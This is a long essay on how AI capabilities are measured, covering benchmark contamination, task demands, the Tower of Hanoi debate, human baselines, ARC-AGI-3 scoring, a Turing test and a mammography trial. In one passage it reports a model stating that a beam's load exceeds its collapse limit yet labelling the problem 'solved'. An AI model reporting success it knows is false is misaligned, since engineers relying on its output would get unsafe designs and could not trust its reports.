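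The comparison was less equal in another respect. Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). That left no room to work through a problem in writing, which later reasoning models do routinely. The paper came out in 2026, but the models are from 2024.

Newer models handle scrambled alphabets much better. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of these models 1,200 problems each from Webb's set. Half the problems used neighboring letters of the scrambled alphabet, and half used letters two places apart.

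| | Neighboring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb's study scored 51.5% on the problems with letters two places apart. GPT-5.4's results make it hard to maintain that language models in general cannot solve analogies in a reordered alphabet. The averages hide some odd failures, though. Qwen scored 3% when repairing a faulty sequence with letters two places apart, but about 75% on the other five tasks.

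GPT-5.4's success is less clearly transfer. All the problems use one scrambled alphabet and had been public for about two years, so they may be in the training data of newer models. Long and colleagues also did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so nobody can calculate how much performance drops on the scrambled one. Generating a new alphabet for each run would be easy and would show whether the models can handle any order or have learned this one.

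### Medical questions with the picture removed

Medical benchmarks often pair a short description of a patient with an X-ray, scan or photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered such questions to see what six models relied on. They chose 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

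| Change to the questions | GPT-5 with the image | GPT-5 without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

The original answer options evidently contained clues to the right answers, since GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to chance. It may have memorized some of the questions, or learned that examiners tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. Still, it scored 29 points higher with the image, so much of its information came from the image.

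The effect of reordering the answer options is less certain. Gu and colleagues interpret the lower text-only score as a sign that models rely on the position of answers. But GPT-5's text-only score fell by only 6 points, and with 175 questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points either way if the two scores are compared as separate samples. The score of another model, o4-mini, didn't change. With the image present, as in ordinary use, GPT-5 did slightly better after the reordering, so its result transferred across at least this small change to the test.

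For 40 other questions, the team replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that only remembered the old answers would have got almost all the altered questions wrong, so these models must have used the new image in many cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may also be due to harder images. They report no scores from doctors on the altered questions, so the method of the worked example can't separate the effect of harder images from the models' weakness.

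The instructions also affect another finding. The researchers criticize models for answering when the image was missing, but the prompt told the models to reply only with an option. GPT-4o often refused anyway, which would be safer in a clinic, but refusing lowered its score to 3.4%, well below chance.

More recent tests also give mixed results. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) examined GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. Emotional wording cut GPT-5's score on the study's main index by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98. But all four models remained good at recognizing urgent cases, and their judgment changed in only about 5% of cases when the researchers altered the story around each case.

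### From one test to another, and to real use

A headline figure for "medical understanding" can vary widely with the benchmark used. In Gu and colleagues' results, GPT-5 scored 87% on OmniMedVQA, 87% on questions from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), 81% on the full NEJM set, 68% on VQA-RAD and 59% on PMC-VQA. All five consist of questions about medical images, but the clinicians who reviewed them found that most JAMA questions need a lot of reasoning and can be answered from the text, while VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA depend on the image and need less reasoning.

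The ranking of the models transferred better than their scores did. GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o on all five benchmarks, by 7 to 17 points. But when the models wrote reports on chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o on all five measures of similarity to the reference reports. Some of these measures reward similar wording, so a good report in a different style can lose points. Even so, a lead on multiple-choice questions did not reliably carry over to a task closer to a radiologist's work.

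Clinical use involves conditions that none of these tests include. Patients leave things out, images arrive late or in poor quality, and a clinician may misread a correct answer or catch a wrong one. Gu and colleagues' stress tests are good evidence that a high benchmark score is a poor guarantee of readiness for the clinic, but they can't measure how much a model would help or harm there. To find out, researchers would have to compare clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes with and without the model, on cases as they arrive.

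## Whether failure shows a lack of ability

A low score can mislead as badly as a high one, because a test may require something besides the ability it is meant to measure. In the terms of Mitchell's fifth principle, a system's performance can then fall below its competence, whereas a shortcut raises performance above competence.

### Knowledge that a test can hide

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. He concluded that they don't yet understand that hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists disagree. As Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a baby who knows the toy is there may forget to look for it or lack the coordination to uncover and grab it. On this view, Piaget's test measured memory and coordination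 as well as knowledge.

Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands, which are different from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand for reading. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examined whether task demands also hide what language models know.

One of their tests used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researchers could ask a model which sentence was more grammatical and have it answer 1 or 2. They could also skip the question and look at the probabilities the model assigns to words. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sentence:

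P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

A model passes by this measure if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. It does not have to interpret a question or match its answer to a number.

Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models generally did better when the researchers used the probabilities directly than when they asked the question. The Pythia and OLMo models scored little better than guessing when asked, so a researcher who only asked might have concluded that they knew no grammar. The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller in larger models. The same pattern appeared in tests of word prediction and number analogies, but it was not statistically significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

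The study used only one wording of each question, and none of the models had been trained to follow instructions, which probably made questions an especially poor way to test them. A critic could also say that preferring a grammatical sentence is not the same as judging it. But children use grammar correctly long before they can explain the rules, and few people would say that these children know no grammar.

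Much larger models can have a similar gap. In October 2026, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang) tested 12 models on engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. The models had to return several quantities and label each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beam problems and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2, although both had calculated the limits accurately in separate questions. In one reply, Opus 5 stated that the load was above the collapse limit but still reported "solved".

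The original wording left one assumption about the beam's support unstated, and most of the impossible beams were possible if the problem was read another way. But when the researchers stated the assumption, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20. They then wrote new problems and asked only whether the beam could carry the load. Both models rejected all 20 impossible beams and none of the 20 possible ones. The short question may have helped by pointing to the issue, but the results show that these models could recognize an impossible beam. An engineer whose software relies on the word "solved" would still get a bad design. Not every model had this weakness, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received in the original format.

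### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed Apple paper from June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, suffer "a complete accuracy collapse" once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size and no tools.

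Most of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves.

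Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and soon scored close to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help.

The table shows how quickly the puzzle grows. It assumes ten tokens per move, an estimate from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple. The last two columns give the chance that a system solves the puzzle perfectly if it gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

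| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect at 99% per move | Perfect at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Apple limited Claude and DeepSeek to 64,000 tokens, which was too few to write out the answer for 13 or more disks, even if they could work out every move. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the first version of the paper went up to 20 disks. The failures with 13 or more disks were evidence only about the output limit.

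A worse flaw was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, but Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding a way. The revised paper leaves out these cases and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

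Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It also had little trouble with a boat that held two, the version in which the models Apple tested had mostly failed with only three pairs. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where there are few valid solutions.

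The criticism does not explain the failures at around eight disks. A correct list of moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and the models Apple tested typically made an invalid move about 40 moves in. Lawsen at first blamed output limits here too, assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step. After commenters corrected this, Lawsen argued that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit. Some do, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early does not explain an invalid move at move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently at around eight disks.

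Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and probably appears many times in their training data.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

A model that fails at a task may know the right algorithm but make mistakes in executing it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that required no planning or factual knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment,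 Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

The table shows why the resulting drop can look like a collapse. A system that gets 99% of moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, with no change in its ability on any single move. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no mistakes is

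H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A constant error rate is not the whole story, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as tasks went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models mostly avoided that effect.

Written reasoning may also drop because the model states the algorithm and writes out the moves without working through them first. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, Zvi quotes someone who repeated the Hanoi test and found that Claude did this above about seven disks.

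Shojaee and colleagues reply that following logical steps reliably is part of reasoning. They compare a model that needs tools with a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. Their use of "reasoning" is fair, but it narrows the finding to the models being unreliable over long sequences of steps, which is different from being unable to reason through a problem at all.

Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, takes the results as further evidence that reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond the kind of material they trained on. In the Communications of the ACM version, *A knockout blow for LLMs*, he concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do better at such tasks. That is a fair standard for a tool, but it doesn't help to show that the models lack a form of reasoning that people have. O'Reilly's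 *Hanoi Turned Upside Down* admits that its writer would get lost somewhere in the 32,767 moves for 15 disks despite knowing the algorithm.

Later models could carry out much longer sequences. In the running-total test, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one reply, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle, with its 1,048,575 moves, by giving small models one move at a time and having them vote. An answer won when it was k votes ahead. If the right answer has one rival and each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

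1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the system makes about one error per million moves, so the chance of a perfect run is 34%. At k = 4, the chance is about 99%. People divided the task into steps, so the success of the whole system does not show that one model could do the task alone.

Single models still had trouble in 2026. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), accuracy on a ten-disk puzzle collapsed as the number of moves requested grew, even though the researchers supplied the algorithm. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar drops on the Tower of Hanoi. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Yiu tested twelve models on tracking a long series of changes. They scored 17% to 42% on their own and 76% to 94% with tools. Yiu attributes the limit to the models' architecture, partly because extra training on ideal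 solutions added less than three points. Unaided accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps, far fewer than GPT-5 managed in the running-total test, so the limit depends heavily on the task. All three papers predate GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot show whether it has the same weakness.

### The record of published failure lists

Critics often argue that a model lacks an ability by listing questions it gets wrong. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that Marcus's lists had aged badly. In January 2020, Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and called the failures a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 could solve most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

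In 2025 Marcus found mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to new questions, such as missing rows in a table of US states, and used them to argue against excitement over AGI. Todd objected that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 without the newer training in reasoning. When Todd tried the questions on o1, he saw none of the same mistakes. His check was informal; for instance, he asked o1 to count the vowels in the names of US states, while Marcus had asked about Canadian provinces.

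Marcus has a good defense. After GPT-3, he wrote that more data would produce more fluent language but not "trustworthy intelligence". This is a claim about reliability, and a later model's success on his examples does not refute it, because a published list can end up in training data and the model may still fail similar questions. Errors in the free version also mattered to the many people who used it. And o1 had improved through extra reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers, so its success doesn't show that more data alone would have been enough. Reliability on simple questions is still a concern. Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* that Google DeepMind released a benchmark in November 2026 to test whether models answer simple questions consistently when asked again or with slight changes.

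This defense supports the claim about reliability, but it gives less support to the idea that the listed failures revealed a limit of the whole approach. Most of the examples were poor predictors of what the next model would do. In 2025 Marcus also drew a conclusion about AGI from a model that was no longer the best available. Researchers could test his view better by choosing the type of question in advance, writing new examples for each new model and tracking the error rate.

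### "It is just predicting the next word"

Some people reject claims about AI abilities without relying on any test. They say a language model is "just" predicting the next word, or is "just" a machine, and so cannot be thinking. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who say this rarely name the ability they think is missing.

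Hussain and colleagues' main argument against dismissing language models as mere word predictors is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, so by the same logic people are "just next-child producers". This doesn't mean that people can't think, because a simple goal can produce a complicated system. Othello-GPT, a small example, developed an internal model of the board by learning to predict moves. They acknowledge, however, that evolution took place in a potentially richer environment than a collection of text, which may have favored abilities that predicting words does not. Their argument shows that training a model to predict words doesn't prove that it can't think, but it leaves open whether models do think.

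The description is also incomplete, because after learning to predict text, most models go through further training that rewards answers people prefer or answers a program can check.

Someone who says a model is just a machine is either defining thinking as human, in which case no evidence could matter, or asking for a high standard of proof. Hussain and colleagues accept that people are too quick to see minds in machines, but want critics to apply the same standards to people, who also fall for simple fallacies and illusions. They don't object to studies of specific weaknesses or to worked-out theories of why text alone cannot give words meaning.

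Facts about training can still be useful when they lead to a testable prediction, such as McCoy and colleagues' prediction about unlikely answers.

### When human standards mislead

Researchers who try not to see human qualities in machines can make the opposite mistake. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines anthropocentric bias as judging models by human standards without good reason, and refusing to consider that a model might have a real ability that works differently from ours. The paper describes two forms of this bias that researchers have neglected.

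Auxiliary oversight means overlooking a factor that keeps a model from showing an ability but is unrelated to that ability. Examples include Apple's original results for 13 or more disks, the ConceptARC images for which models stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, and the ARC-AGI-3 games in which GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning.

Mechanistic chauvinism means dismissing an ability because the model's method is not a human one. For example, it would be a mistake to say that Claude cannot really add just because it does not use the method taught in school.

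A defender of AI could misuse the idea of auxiliary factors to blame any failure on the test, so this explanation also needs a control experiment. If a particular demand caused the failure, removing it should improve the result. In Yang and Wang's test with beams, a simpler question did produce the right judgment. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues shortened the answers to the Tower of Hanoi, the results did not improve, so output length is a poor explanation for the failures at eight disks.

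### What a negative claim should report

A claim that a model cannot do something needs at least as much detail as a claim that it can, because a different prompt or a newer model may overturn it. A well-supported report gives:

- the exact model and the date of the test
- the settings, including reasoning effort, tools and the limit on output
- every prompt and answer format the researchers tried, including any that worked
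- a check that each problem has a solution and that the answer fits within the limit
- the number of attempts
- the results of people who took the same test under similar conditions

The number of attempts matters even when a model fails every time. If a model succeeds with probability r on each independent attempt, it fails 25 times in a row with probability (1 − r)^25. That probability is 5% when r is about 11%, so 25 failures do not rule out a success rate of up to about 11%. By the same 5% threshold, ten failures do not rule out a success rate of up to 26%.

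Apple's tests, published in June 2025, could support the claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, a 64,000-token limit and no tools, almost never wrote out a valid solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi in 25 attempts. It usually went wrong within about the first 100 moves, and giving it the algorithm did not help. To support a claim that people would have done better, Apple would also have needed to ask people to write down all 1,023 moves for the same puzzle.

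## Which humans, and how much better

Like Apple, many researchers report AI scores without human ones. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced benchmarks on which models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, meaning a human score to compare with the AI score. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people behind it, and only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers may have run these tests carefully, but readers can't tell from the papers.

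Marcus and Davis's fourth question asks which humans an AI system has beaten, and by how much. To answer it, a reader needs to know:

- who took part, how many there were and how the researchers found them
- what they earned, and for doing what
- how much time they had, and which tools
- whether the human figure is a mean, a median or the best result
- whether it leaves out people who gave up or seemed careless

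*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report much of this information, as well as any differences between the human test and the AI test.

### How a human score can change

Kang and colleagues measured how much test conditions affect human scores. In the main online part of their study, 100 people each answered 240 two-option questions from ten image benchmarks. They got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat the human score from the first condition and 6 beat the score from the second.

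Few researchers would base a human score on images shown for 80 milliseconds, but less obvious choices about how to test people can affect the score even more. The published human score on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored only 60.6% on a sample of its questions in the easiest condition, where guessing would give 50%. They saw the images at most 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, which probably explains much of the gap. A model that scored 80% would be about 19 points below the published human score but about 19 points above Kang and colleagues' participants.

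Which people to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. That sample would suit a claim about people in general, but a claim that an AI can replace specialists requires a comparison with specialists. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design and interpret research experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they started.

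At least two of these experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This standard is demanding, and it becomes more so as more experts attempt the task. If an AI were exactly as good as a typical expert, so that every competitor was equally likely to come first, it would beat the better of two experts one time in three and the best of nine one time in ten. A report that such an AI "falls short of the expert baseline" would be true, but readers could easily take it to mean the AI is worse than most experts.

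Careless participants cause the opposite problem. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and models at telling whether "they" refers to one person or several, and it discarded 23 of 41 crowdworkers, largely for inattention. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English got 68.5% right and local students got 80.8%, though the groups were too small for the difference to be reliable. Researchers have good reason to drop people who aren't paying attention, but they need a separate check for attention, because dropping people for wrong answers is bound to raise the human score.

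### The people who tested ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation ran an unusually large human study for its games, recruiting members of the public in San Francisco without selecting them for any special skill. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 people. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. Testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30.

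About ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its developers revised or dropped the others. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by design. This is still a useful check, because it rules out impossible puzzles like the ones Apple included by mistake. But it shows little about how many people can solve a game. Suppose that 20% of people can solve a particular game and that ten try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

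1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 = 0.62

so a game that defeats four people in five would pass more often than not.

ARC Prize has published the number of plays and solutions for each of the 25 public games. In total, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All 10 people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80.

Some of the failures probably reflect motivation. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people gave up long before the time limit. Because people earned $5 for each game they solved, it made sense to leave a hard game for an easier one. They might have finished more games if the foundation had paid them to persist. But the foundation also excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, and it did not count plays of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. Both rules probably make the human results look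 better.

### How the score works

The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took to finish it, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions penalizes trial and error. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The maximum is 115%, according to both the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation, although the equation printed in the paper puts the square outside the brackets, which would allow 132%.

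Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, where S₁ is the score on level 1, and so on,

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The game score also has a cap that depends on the levels completed. An AI that finishes only the first four of five levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 67%, however few actions it uses. Finishing all five raises the cap to 100%. The final score is the average over all the games.

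The baseline h is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number finished. Until April 2026 it was the second-best player's count, which ARC Prize replaced because one lucky run could influence it too much.

In an invented example, ten ordinary players try a level. Six finish it and four give up. The two middle action counts among the finishers are 30 and 40, so the baseline is 40 actions.

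| Tester | Actions | Score on the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 115% |
| 2 | 25 | 115% |
| 3 | 30 | 115% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% |
| 5 | 60 | 44% |
| 6 | 90 | 20% |
| 7–10 | gave up | 0% |

The ten testers average 51%, although the "human baseline" is 100% by definition. Most of the shortfall comes from the four who gave up, who each count as zero in the average but have no effect on the baseline. Without them, the average would be 85%.

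The real results follow the same pattern. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. People could still have solved every game, because a game counts as solvable if only two players succeed. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the average. It can hardly have averaged the scores of people who each played all 25 public games, since testers got through about nine games in a session. *Tycho* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for these games, also notes that the public files lack stable identifiers for following one person from game to game.

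*momom2's shortform*, a forum critique, estimates from the paper's graphs that the human average is between 40% and 80%. It calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get the desired result. The objection is fair, because the human figure counts solvable games and the AI figure measures efficiency. But there was a real gap in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5% and the average tester would have scored far more by the same formula.

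For a collection of games called AI GameStore, *VISTA* (2026) sets the human mark of 100 at the median score of everyone who played a game, so people who did badly lower it. A score of 100 there means matching a typical player, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 it means finishing every level about as efficiently as a typical person who succeeded.

### Fewer actions on 96% of levels

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison covers the levels Astra completed, which were nearly all of them.

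On each of those levels, Astra beat at least half of the people who finished and everyone who did not, which is not the same as doing better than 96% of people. In the invented example, an AI that took 35 actions would beat seven of the ten testers and score 115% on the level, even though the other three were faster. Under the old rule, which used the second-best player's 25 actions as the baseline, it would have scored 51%.

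Beating the baseline puts an AI ahead of more of the testers on hard levels than on easy ones. Only two people finished the last level of sp80, so the baseline there is the slower one's count, and an AI that beat it would do better than at least 11 of the 12 people who played. But that baseline depends on one person's performance on one day. Comparing the AI with every recorded human play, as *Tycho* does for the public games, shows more clearly where it ranks.

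Astra's score of 98.6% in this run also doesn't show the size of its lead, because scores are capped. An AI that uses half as many actions as the baseline would otherwise get a level score of 400%, but with the caps it can score the same as one that only just beats the baseline.

The count includes only moves in the game. Astra could reason between moves for as long as its settings allowed, while people were under time pressure. The testers' bonus rewarded solving games, not using fewer moves, so they might have used fewer if ARC Prize had paid them to. The models had no instruction to use fewer moves either, since OpenAI notes that they are not told how they will be scored.

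This result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that people would remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It is good evidence that Astra, with its adapter, can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind in fewer moves than a typical member of the public who succeeds at it. It does not show whether Astra thinks about the games as people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that even a close match between human and AI moves would not establish that both had learned the same abstractions.

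### GPT-4.5 in a five-minute conversation

A Turing test compares an AI system with people and uses people as the judges. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran one in which each judge messaged a person and an AI system at the same time. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 online workers, who received $13.75 for about 50 minutes. They took turns as judges and human competitors. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the median game had only eight messages.

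The prompt made a large difference. It told GPT-4.5 to act like a quiet 19-year-old interested in internet culture and video games, use some slang, leave out final periods and keep most replies under five words. Jones and Bergen chose it as the most successful of five prompts in a preliminary study. When the prompt gave GPT-4.5 only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge it was human, judges picked it as the human 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

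A perfect imitation of the human competitors would score 50%, because judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games, or 73%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 78%, so chance does not explain why it scored above 50%. GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the human competitors did. Some of those people may not have tried very hard, since their pay did not depend on convincing anyone.

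An earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), shows why the human figure matters. Judges talked to one partner at a time. They took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and recognized real people as human 67% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore 13 points behind, although 54% on its own sounds like a tie.

Jones and Bergen ask whether the model or the prompt's writer deserves credit for the 2025 result, and call this "a distinction without a difference". That is reasonable if the claim is that GPT-4.5 can impersonate someone, because anybody could give it such a prompt. But a report that leaves out the prompt would still mislead readers about how human GPT-4.5 seems without it.

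The result is weaker evidence about intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their reasons for a verdict were most often about style, and they often correctly judged a witness to be human when it lacked some piece of knowledge. A model can win mainly by style if that is how judges mainly decide, though Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot be enough, since the model has to seem more human than a real person each time. They describe the test as one of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. The result supports the claim that GPT-4.5, with a well-chosen prompt, could pass for a stranger in a short text conversation with an untrained judge. Experts with an hour to ask questions might do better at identifying the model.

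### Radiologists with and without AI

The Swedish mammography trial compared two ways of running a screening program. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other, AI software estimated the risk of cancer and helped radiologists look for it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

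Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. This measure is called sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. Screening therefore found 80.5% of the AI group's cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55).

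The improvement came mainly from the extra cancers that screening with AI found, about 1.4 per 1,000 women. There were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed before the next round of screening. Finding them early may have helped some of these women, but we can't tell how many from sensitivity alone.

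Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the improvement did not come from calling more healthy women back. The review reports that radiologists also had 44.2% less reading to do.

Even a large trial can leave the size of a difference uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the final results, the 95% intervals for sensitivity were 76.4% to 84.2% with AI and 68.9% to 78.3% without. The evidence that AI support raised sensitivity is fairly good (p = 0.031), but the true gain could be well above or below the estimated 6.7 points.

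The human baseline here is unusually relevant because the radiologists were doing their normal work, reading images of women who came for screening. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group had easier cases. The trial therefore supports the claim that this way of using AI improved cancer detection in a program where two radiologists normally read every image. Multiple-choice medical questions cannot provide this kind of evidence from real use.

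Radiologists read the images in both groups, so the trial does not show that AI is better than radiologists. Showing that would require testing the software alone. The review describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.04. This supports the claim that the software detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, but not that it detected more.

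## Whether outsiders can test the system

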